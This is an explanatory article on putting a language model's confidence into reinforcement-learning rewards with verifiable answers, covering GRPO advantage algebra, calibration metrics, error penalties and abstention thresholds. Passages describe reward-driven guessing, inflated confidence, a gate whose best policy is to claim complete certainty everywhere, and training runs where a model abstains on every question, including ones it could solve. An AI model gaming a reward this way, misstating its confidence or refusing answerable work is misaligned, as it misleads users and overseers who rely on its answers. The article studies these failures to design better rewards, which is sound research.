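# Model confidence as a reward signal in reinforcement learning with verifiable answers

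## What does it mean to put a model's confidence into the reward?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses to a question, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the right ones more probable. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and code, where it has become the standard way to improve a model's reasoning. The reward ordinarily depends only on whether the answer is correct, so a response that guesses the right number gets the same reward as one that works it out.

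Some researchers now also include a measure of the model's confidence in the reward. This is part of a wider change that Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trace in their survey, *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*. People used to attach an uncertainty score to a finished output, and they are starting to steer the system with it during both training and use. "Confidence" covers several quantities that behave quite differently, and there are several ways to put any of them into a reward.

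### The binary reward

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for training a language model after its initial training on text. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly relied on a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a simple script compared the final number in the response with the known answer. For instruction following, each type of constraint had its own small test. Code allows a stronger check, since the verifier can run the program against test cases.

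*Tulu 3* set the fixed reward at 10, while most later work uses 1. The choice makes no difference under today's dominant algorithm, and the reason for this becomes important when the reward includes the model's confidence.

### GRPO on one group of rollouts

The algorithm updates the model based on how much better or worse a response's reward is than the model's usual reward on that question. This difference is called the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, estimates the usual reward with a critic, a network that learns to predict the reward. The critic is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computing time. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) therefore introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic.

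GRPO takes a question and samples a group of rollouts, meaning complete responses, often 8 or 16 of them. The checker supplies a reward for each. GRPO then compares each rollout with its own group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. Training makes those tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A clipping rule limits the size of each update.

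Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If six of the eight are correct, each correct rollout gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Whichever outcome is rarer in the group gets the stronger push per rollout, upwards for correct rollouts and downwards for wrong ones.

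Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, derive the general formula for rewards of 1 and 0. The same steps work for any two reward values. Let a fraction r of the group receive the higher reward a, and the rest the lower reward b. The group mean is b + r(a − b). The higher reward lies (1 − r)(a − b) above that mean, and the lower reward lies r(a − b) below it. The standard deviation is (a − b)√(r(1 − r)). Dividing gives

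advantage of the higher-paid rollouts = √((1 − r)/r)

advantage of the lower-paid rollouts = −√(r/(1 − r))

Both a and b have dropped out, and only the fraction r remains. Rewards of 10 and 0, or of 1 and 0.98, therefore train the model exactly as rewards of 1 and 0 do. This can be a problem when a confidence term is meant as a slight correction to a correctness reward. In a group where every rollout is correct, only the confidence term varies, and dividing by the standard deviation scales its variation up to the size that variation in correctness would have. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the size of the gap between rewards does matter there.

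If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) points out that if the model solves a question with probability p, a group of G rollouts is all correct or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts and a 95% success rate, this probability is about two thirds. *DAPO* (2025), another variant of GRPO, discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full.

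Bay and Yearick also prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one question is the contrast between its correct and wrong rollouts multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With k of G rollouts correct, this multiplier is √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest when half the rollouts are correct and zero when all are correct or all are wrong. A confidence term changes this pattern because it can make rewards differ within an all-correct or all-wrong group, so a question that would have produced no update produces one based only on confidence.

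### Where the confidence number comes from

The most direct source of a model's confidence is a number it writes next to its answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats a response as a reasoning trace, then an answer, then a value between 0 and 1 estimating the probability that the answer is right. Stated confidence takes only a few tokens and needs no access to the model's internals. It is also the easiest kind of confidence to change, because training can alter those last few tokens without changing the answer.

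That independence creates a problem for GRPO, which assigns one advantage to the whole response. A badly chosen confidence number at the end therefore lowers the advantage for the reasoning that led to a correct answer. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) splits the response into a solution block and a confidence block, each with its own advantage. The position of the number also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning, which can depend only on the question, from confidence stated afterward, which can depend on the whole attempt.

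Token confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns as it writes. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, set out four versions, each an average over all the tokens of a response:

- Self-certainty measures how far the distribution over possible next tokens lies from a uniform one.
- Negative entropy measures how concentrated that distribution is.
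- Average log-probability looks only at the tokens the model actually wrote.
- Probability disparity is the gap between the two likeliest tokens.

All four measures require access to these probabilities but add almost no computation, because the sampler already computes them. They can also rise without any change to the answer. The average covers the whole response, most of which is reasoning, so shorter or more predictable wording can raise it whatever the answer is.

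*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) defines agreement confidence as the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. Measuring it in a deployed reasoning model takes a lot of compute, since every extra sample requires another full reasoning trace. It adds almost no compute during GRPO training, which already samples a group of answers. The measure is coarse, because eight samples can yield only multiples of one eighth. Agreement depends only on final answers, so a rollout can't raise it through wording, but training can raise it by making the rollouts converge on a single answer, even if that answer is wrong. Agreement is also hard to define for code, since two programs can do the same job and look very different.

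Another source of confidence scores is PPO's critic, which GRPO removed. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the critic's output at the final token as the confidence score. The critic learns by minimising the squared error between its prediction and the reward. When the reward is 1 or 0, predicting the probability of success minimises the expected error, so in theory the output tends towards that probability. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) uses critic outputs in a similar way for numerical predictions such as prices. This approach needs no extra tokens, but the critic is a second network that must be trained and kept running after training ends. The model cannot write the score itself, but it can still influence it, because the critic takes the response as input and different wording around the same answer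 may produce a different score.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Discrimination means that correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. The table below shows eight answers, four of them correct, with three invented sets of confidence scores.

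| Answer | Correct? | Constant | Sorted | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 2 | yes | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 3 | yes | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | no | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 5 | yes | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 6 | no | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 7 | no | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 8 | no | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| **Expected calibration error** | | 0 | 0 | 0.425 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
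| **Brier score** | | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| **Coverage at 25% risk** | | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. In the constant column, all eight answers share one bin with confidence 0.5 and accuracy 0.5, so ECE is zero even though the scores carry no information about which answers to trust. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a constant equal to average accuracy always has perfect calibration, and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes zero ECE with chance-level ranking as a degenerate case. A low ECE in a results table should therefore be read alongside a measure of discrimination.

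ECE also depends on the choice of bins, as Pavlenko and colleagues warn. With a single bin, it compares only average confidence with average accuracy. A model could then give 0.75 to answers that are right a quarter of the time and 0.25 to an equal number of answers that are right three quarters of the time, and still have an ECE of zero.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. The eight answers make 16 such pairs. In the sorted column, you would win 9 times, tie 6 times and lose once. A tie conventionally counts as half a win, so the AUROC is 12 out of 16, or 0.75. In the constant column every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The formula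 in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only strict wins, and applied literally it would give a constant a score of 0. The treatment of ties matters for models that state the same few numbers repeatedly, because many of their pairs will tie.

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. The inflated scores rank them exactly as the sorted scores do, so the AUROC is the same, even though 0.90 is far too high for answers that are right one time in four.

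The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination. The constant and sorted columns are both perfectly calibrated, so the drop from 0.25 to 0.19 comes entirely from discrimination. The sorted and inflated columns have the same ranking, and the score rises to 0.42 because of calibration, as each wrong answer at 0.90 adds a squared error of 0.81. The Brier score is often used in rewards because it is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one.

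Coverage at risk is closer to what a user needs. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the largest fraction of answers a user can accept while keeping their error rate within a limit. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) had already reported the maximum coverage at a desired risk level. With a limit of 25%, a user of the sorted scores can accept the four answers at 0.75, one of which is wrong. A user of the inflated scores can accept the same four, but only by setting the threshold above 0.90. With constant scores, the user can only accept all eight answers, half of which are wrong, or none.

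These metrics normally pool answers from many questions, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues therefore single out within-question discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem. If a model's confidence in every rollout equaled its true success rate on that question, the model would be perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC could be high over a mix of easy and hard questions. But all rollouts for the same question would have the same confidence, so GRPO could not use confidence to distinguish between them.

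### Four cases and four uses

A threshold on confidence divides answers into certain and uncertain, and the checker divides them into correct and wrong, which gives four cases. A correct answer with high confidence is the best outcome. A correct answer with low confidence may be a lucky guess or real progress on a problem at the edge of the model's ability, and neither the checker nor the confidence score can show which. A wrong answer with high confidence is the most likely to mislead a user. A wrong answer with low confidence at least comes with a warning, but abstaining would be better where the system allows it.

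The binary reward reduces the four cases to two. The next table compares it with simple examples of the four ways of using confidence, for answers with confidence 0.9 and 0.3, and with a threshold of 0.5 where one is needed.

| Reward | Correct, 0.9 | Correct, 0.3 | Wrong, 0.9 | Wrong, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate: pay correct answers above 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
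| Weight: correctness × confidence | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Thing scored: correctness − squared error | 0.99 | 0.51 | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| Substitute: confidence alone | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A confidence gate decides which correct answers are rewarded. The gate in the table rewards only the certain ones, but a designer could just as well reward only the uncertain ones. The gate's effect under GRPO is stronger than its table row suggests, because r in the advantage formula becomes the fraction of rollouts that are rewarded, which may be much smaller than the fraction that are correct. Suppose four of the eight rollouts in a group are correct, and only one of those four is above the confidence threshold. The binary reward gives an advantage of +1 to each correct rollout and −1 to each incorrect one. The gate gives +2.65 to the one certain correct rollout and −0.38 to the other seven, so training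 pushes down the probability of three correct rollouts along with the four incorrect ones.

A confidence weight scales the reward gradually, so a small change in confidence can't add or remove the whole reward. The weight has an effect only when confidence varies within the group. If all eight rollouts have a confidence of 0.6, rewards of 1 and 0 become 0.6 and 0, and the standardised advantages don't change. In the same situation, a gate rewards either all the correct rollouts or none, which in effect decides whether to train on the question at all. Li and colleagues bring confidence in one step later, in the baseline that GRPO subtracts. They add a term that grows when the correct rollouts are also the ones whose probability has risen most relative to a reference model, which keeps those rollouts from dominating the update.

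When confidence is used as a gate or a weight, it helps determine how much reward an answer gets. The reward can also score the confidence itself. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the example in the table, gives 1 or 0 for correctness and then subtracts the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome. Of the rewards in the table, only RLCR gives a wrong answer at 0.9 confidence a lower reward than a wrong answer at 0.3. It needs a confidence value on a probability scale, such as stated confidence or a critic's estimate of a 0-or-1 reward. Entropy and self-certainty would first need to be converted.

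Substitution removes the checker and rewards the model's confidence instead. Jin and colleagues divide such methods into those that reward agreement, using the group's majority answer in place of a known solution, and those that reward token confidence directly. These methods are attractive where answers are hard to check, such as in large software projects without good test suites. Their drawback is that a confident error earns as much as a confident success, as the last row of the table shows.

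Some methods do not fit a single row. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* makes the size of the reward proportional to the distance between an answer's confidence and a threshold. The reward is positive for correct answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and negative otherwise. This method scores confidence, but it also uses a threshold, like a gate, and a sliding scale, like a weight.

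Thresholds also appear in two places that are easy to confuse. A gate applies its threshold during training to choose which rollouts to reward, so changing it changes what the model learns. A user applies one after training to choose which answers to accept, and changing it affects which answers the user sees but not the model itself. Wu and colleagues, for example, train a model to state its confidence, then replace every answer whose confidence is below the user's chosen threshold with an abstention.

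## Why does a correctness-only reward encourage guessing, and how does an error penalty change that?

A correctness-only reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer. If the model has a probability q of getting a question right, answering earns q on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever q is above zero. Even picking a stranger's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, earns more on average than abstaining.

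Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that on tests graded right or wrong, some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about which answers the grader will accept. If there are finitely many plausible answers and one of them is right, at least one must have a nonzero probability of being right, while abstaining scores zero. They compare language models to students who bluff in exams. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

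Under GRPO, this reward can only reduce abstention. In a group with at least one correct rollout, abstentions score below the group mean, so training makes them less probable, along with the wrong answers. In a group with no correct rollout, every reward is 0 and nothing changes. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions with a right-or-wrong reward, and its abstention rate quickly fell almost to zero.

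A leaderboard that reports only accuracy hides the errors that guessing produces. Kalai and colleagues' later article in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy despite making nearly four times as many errors. Deducting even a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

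### Overconfidence after training

A model can guess on every question and still report accurately how likely each guess is to be right. Whether training also inflates the model's confidence must therefore be measured separately.

The problem is older than RLVR. Developers trained earlier chat models mainly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model predicts which responses people would prefer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. Models without preference training gave a spread of ratings, while models with it gave mostly high ones. Leng and colleagues traced this to the reward models. They made two copies of the same answer, attached a high confidence rating to one and a low rating to the other, and compared the reward models' scores. ArmoRM scored the high-confidence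 copy higher for 97% of good answers and 87% of bad ones. Tulu 2 DPO had a weaker bias, scoring that copy higher about 60% of the time for both good and bad answers.

A program that checks only the answer can't have this bias, because it never reads the confidence. But it also does nothing to reduce existing overconfidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on known correct answers. The paper trains three Qwen3 models each way, using 500 examples per task, and measures confidence as the probability of the "decision token", the single token that names the chosen option. The table gives results for the smallest and largest models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, with ECE in percentage points.

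| Training | Accuracy, 1.7B | ECE, 1.7B | Accuracy, 8B | ECE, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.5% | 29.9 | 80.5% | 16.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.6% | 7.4 | 81.3% | 6.0 |
| RLVR with GRPO | 73.7% | 24.4 | 83.8% | 14.8 |

RLVR improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did, but supervised fine-tuning left a much smaller calibration error. This pattern broadly held on a content-moderation task and on two datasets outside the training data.

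In these results, RLVR preserved existing overconfidence. The base models gave nearly every answer a probability close to 1, so their ECE was close to their error rate. Under RLVR, the 1.7B model's error rate fell from 32.5% to 26.3% and its ECE fell by a similar amount, so it became better calibrated mostly by being right more often. The comparison with the supervised models also doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because those models learned to name an option directly, whereas the RLVR models reasoned first.

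Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the base models and found that the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to almost 100% of them, depending on the model and task. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and these models rarely produced a less confident decision.

To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues took questions that a model had answered with near certainty and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The model switched to the new option in 92% to 100% of cases, and was again almost certain. They conclude that the decision token only repeats the conclusion already reached in the reasoning. Its probability is high because the preceding text leaves only one sensible continuation, whether or not that text is right.

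That diagnosis covers one kind of token confidence, measured at one token. Separate rollouts could each be nearly certain of a different answer, and agreement confidence would still be low. To fix the problem, Yaldiz and colleagues train the decision token directly, towards the chosen option when it is right and towards equal probabilities for all options when it is wrong. This lowered ECE by up to 9 points compared with ordinary RLVR, at similar accuracy.

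### The answer threshold

A penalty for wrong answers makes some guesses not worth taking. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. The expected reward for answering is

q − L(1 − q) = (1 + L)q − L

Since abstaining earns 0, answering pays only when

q > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. For each of four penalties, the table lists this threshold and the expected reward for answering at four levels of q.

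| Penalty L | Answer threshold | q = 0.3 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The threshold is the lowest chance of success at which an answer is worth giving, so average accuracy on answered questions should be higher than the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, show that this accuracy would be at least L/(1 + L) for a model that knew its true chances and followed the rule perfectly. They add that a trained model may do neither, so the formula does not guarantee its accuracy.

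A designer can also start from a threshold t and work out the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 0.75 needs a penalty of 3, and one of 0.99 needs a penalty of 99. Kalai and colleagues' preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75; a penalty of 2 produces a threshold of two thirds. The *Nature* article has the correct value.

Rewarding abstention has the same effect as penalizing errors. If abstaining gives a reward of u, the threshold becomes (L + u)/(1 + L). With no penalty and 0.75 points for "I don't know", the threshold is 0.75, the same as with a penalty of 3. These two schemes are equivalent under GRPO because one set of rewards is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other, and neither shifting nor rescaling changes GRPO's advantages.

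The threshold also governs what happens inside a single GRPO group. Suppose that of G rollouts, c are correct, w are wrong and the rest abstain. The group's mean reward is (c − Lw)/G. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive when this mean is negative, which is when

c/(c + w) < L/(1 + L)

Training therefore makes abstention more likely when the accuracy of the rollouts that answered is below the threshold. In a group with four correct answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, two thirds of the answers are correct. With a penalty of 1, each abstention has an advantage of −0.30. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold above two thirds, so the advantage becomes +0.15.

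The exact size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups like this one, which contain all three outcomes. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, there are only two reward values, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels L. He and colleagues found that groups with all three outcomes were rare in their training runs and became rarer over time. The choice between a penalty of 3 and one of 9 may therefore matter less under GRPO than we would expect from the algebra. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the penalty's size affects the advantages in every group that has a wrong answer and some other outcome.

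### Telling the model the threshold

Some human exams, including older versions of the American SAT, penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to mainstream AI benchmarks and stating them in the question. Under their sample instruction, the model should answer only if its confidence is above t, and the penalty for a mistake is t/(1 − t).

One reason to state the penalty in the question is that the right penalty depends on the use. Making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the safe load of a lift, and developers are unlikely to agree on one penalty for everything. If the question gives the penalty, the grading is fair even when the number is arbitrary. The other reason is that when the penalty is hidden, model rankings depend on its size. A model that guesses readily ranks higher when the penalty is small and a more cautious one ranks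 higher when it is large, so no imperfect model can be best in general. A model that is given the penalty can adjust, and could in principle be best at every setting.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tests whether open scoring, where the prompt states how answers are scored, would encourage developers to adopt a fix for hallucination. The fix has the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. Without any stated penalty, it lowered GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. With an error penalty of 1, the fix would have raised the score for the same outputs from 0.05 to 0.28. When the prompt stated the scoring, the fix helped all four models tested at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The result at 0 is weaker evidence because that test used a different fix, which picks the better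 of two answers.

The four models in that test, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the fix, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found even less response to stated penalties. The study gave 11 leading models of the time questions in grade-school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 written into the prompt. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, and their error rates hardly changed. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure, yet error rates stayed above 10%. Models may find it easier to notice that they don't know one of SimpleQA's obscure facts than that they have made a mistake in a chain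 of reasoning, which could explain why they responded less in this study. Both studies imply that stating a penalty has little effect on a model that hasn't learned to act on it.

Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so tests with no stated penalty are closer to ordinary use. A different objection arises if their argument is applied to training. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents its results as a "dynamical caveat" to error-penalised scoring, meaning that training can fail to produce the right behaviour even when the reward favours it. For example, the model can drift into abstaining on everything.

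### When the penalty depends on stated confidence

A designer may want the model to answer every question and state its confidence, but penalize it only for confident mistakes. Suppose the cut-off is 0.9. If the model states a confidence of 0.9 or more, it earns 1 for a correct answer and loses L for a wrong one. If it states less, it earns 0 whether or not the answer is correct.

This does not by itself teach the model to state 0.9 when it is at least 90% sure. The model chooses between the same two expected rewards as before, (1 + L)q − L for a number above the cut-off and 0 for a number below it, and neither depends on where the designer put the cut-off. A model that maximises reward therefore states a number above the cut-off whenever q exceeds L/(1 + L).

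| Cut-off | Penalty L | States a number above the cut-off when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | q > 0.5 | Overstates confidence for q between 0.5 and 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | q > 0.9 | Reports the correct side |
| 0.5 | 9 | q > 0.9 | Understates confidence for q between 0.5 and 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.9 and a penalty of 1, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.2 if the model's stated confidence is 0.95, and zero if it is 0.6. The penalty L must equal t/(1 − t) for a confident answer's expected reward to turn positive exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the cut-off t. A gate that rewards confident correct answers but doesn't penalize confident errors has L = 0. If the gate uses stated confidence, the best policy is then to state complete certainty on every question.

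Even when the penalty matches the cut-off, the model has no reason to state its confidence precisely. Above the cut-off, stating 0.91 earns the same reward as stating 0.99, so the model can learn from this rule only whether an answer belongs above or below the cut-off.

### What happened when researchers trained with a fixed penalty

TruthRL uses GRPO with rewards of +1 for correct answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for errors, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above 0.5. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else, including abstentions. The table gives Llama's averages over the four sets when the model also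 received retrieved documents. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Reward in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| Correct +1, all else −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
| Correct +1, abstain 0, wrong −1 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |

Scoring abstentions separately from errors lowered the share of correct answers by 7.8 points and the share of wrong answers by 28.9 points. If the two trained models differed only in which answers they withheld, about 21% of the withheld answers would have been correct, well below the 50% threshold. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-way reward answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

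Wei and colleagues also tried paying different amounts for abstention, with the error penalty held at 1. These are the results for Llama on CRAG with retrieval:

| Abstention reward | Answer threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

All three outcomes changed in the direction expected from the threshold. Wei and colleagues prefer the neutral reward because it has the highest truthfulness score, defined as the share correct minus the share wrong. But that score is just the average neutral reward, so it favors the model trained with that reward. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with the half-point reward scores 51.6 and the model trained with the neutral reward scores 49.2.

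They also tried a more elaborate reward. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each training question, and if none was correct, they gave the model the full reward for abstaining on that question. This slightly lowered the average truthfulness score, from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the list of unanswerable questions going out of date as the model improved.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, take the same approach to medical multiple-choice questions and competition mathematics. They fix the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and tune the abstention reward u, so the answer threshold is (1 + u)/2. The same u can have different effects on the two kinds of question. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time and earns −0.5 on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever u is below −0.5.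 On an open-ended mathematics problem, a blind guess is almost never right, so guessing is better only if u is close to −1 or lower.

Mohamadi and colleagues varied the error penalty in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation, training a separate model for each penalty. They used Dr. GRPO on logic puzzles in which the model must work out who is lying. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained without a penalty almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%. That model had learned to distinguish hard puzzles from easy ones, since it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones.

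They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5 4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems:

| Penalty L | Answer threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

The penalty of 1 was well worth it, since it removed almost half the errors and only one point of correct answers. Raising the penalty to 10 removed another 3.5 points of errors, but also nearly 25 points of correct answers. That was still worthwhile under the larger penalty, because about 88% of the additional withheld answers would have been right, just under the 91% needed to justify answering. It would be a very bad trade for a user who gives errors and correct answers equal weight.

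Mohamadi and colleagues also compared their Reinforced Hesitation models with one trained in the style of RLCR, which outputs its confidence. A threshold is then used to decide whether to give the answer or abstain. The two approaches did equally well when there was no penalty for errors, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when errors were penalized.

One way to recover correct answers lost to abstention is to ask the most cautious model first and pass the question to a less cautious one whenever it abstains. On MATH, this got 90.0% right with an average of 1.6 queries per problem, but errors went back up to about 10%. Asking the same model again also works. The puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 went from 77.5% to 92.5% correct when it could retry up to 64 times after abstaining. Its abstentions were therefore partly due to chance in sampling, so an "I don't know" does not necessarily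 mean the model can't solve the problem.

Training was less reliable with high penalties. With a penalty of 20 on the logic puzzles, the model abstained on every question and so received zero reward. Answering selectively would have scored higher, but training failed to find that policy. The model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 under the same scoring.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a similar failure on GSM8K, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. For that accuracy, the break-even penalty is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. After 100 steps of GRPO with a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of problems, about as often as before. With four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. The answer threshold in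 those runs was about 0.90, so a model that assessed each problem separately should have kept answering the ones it reliably solved. It seems to have learned a single policy for the whole dataset, based on its average accuracy.

These runs may have stopped too early to settle the matter. Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model, trained with an error penalty of 10, abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but on only 10% by step 300. But a model can recover this way only if it still makes some attempts for training to reward. At 99% abstention, only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one attempt.

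## What is reinforced when correct answers are split into certain and uncertain ones?

Suppose a model answers one question eight times. Four rollouts are correct, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30. The other four are wrong, with confidences of 0.85, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20. A confidence gate gives 1 to each correct answer at or above its threshold and 0 to every other answer. The GRPO advantages change as the threshold rises:

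| Threshold | Correct answers rewarded | Advantage, rewarded | Advantage, correct but below threshold | Advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | +1.00 | (none) | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 0.8 | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.97 | 0 | (none) | 0 | 0 |

Training penalizes a correct answer below the confidence threshold as much as a wrong one, because both earn a reward of 0. With a threshold of 0.8, a third of the penalized rollouts are correct. To ignore the uncertain correct answers instead, a designer would have to remove them from the group before computing the advantages. The two certain correct answers would then get advantages of +1.41 and the four wrong ones −0.71, and training would neither reinforce nor penalize the two uncertain correct answers.

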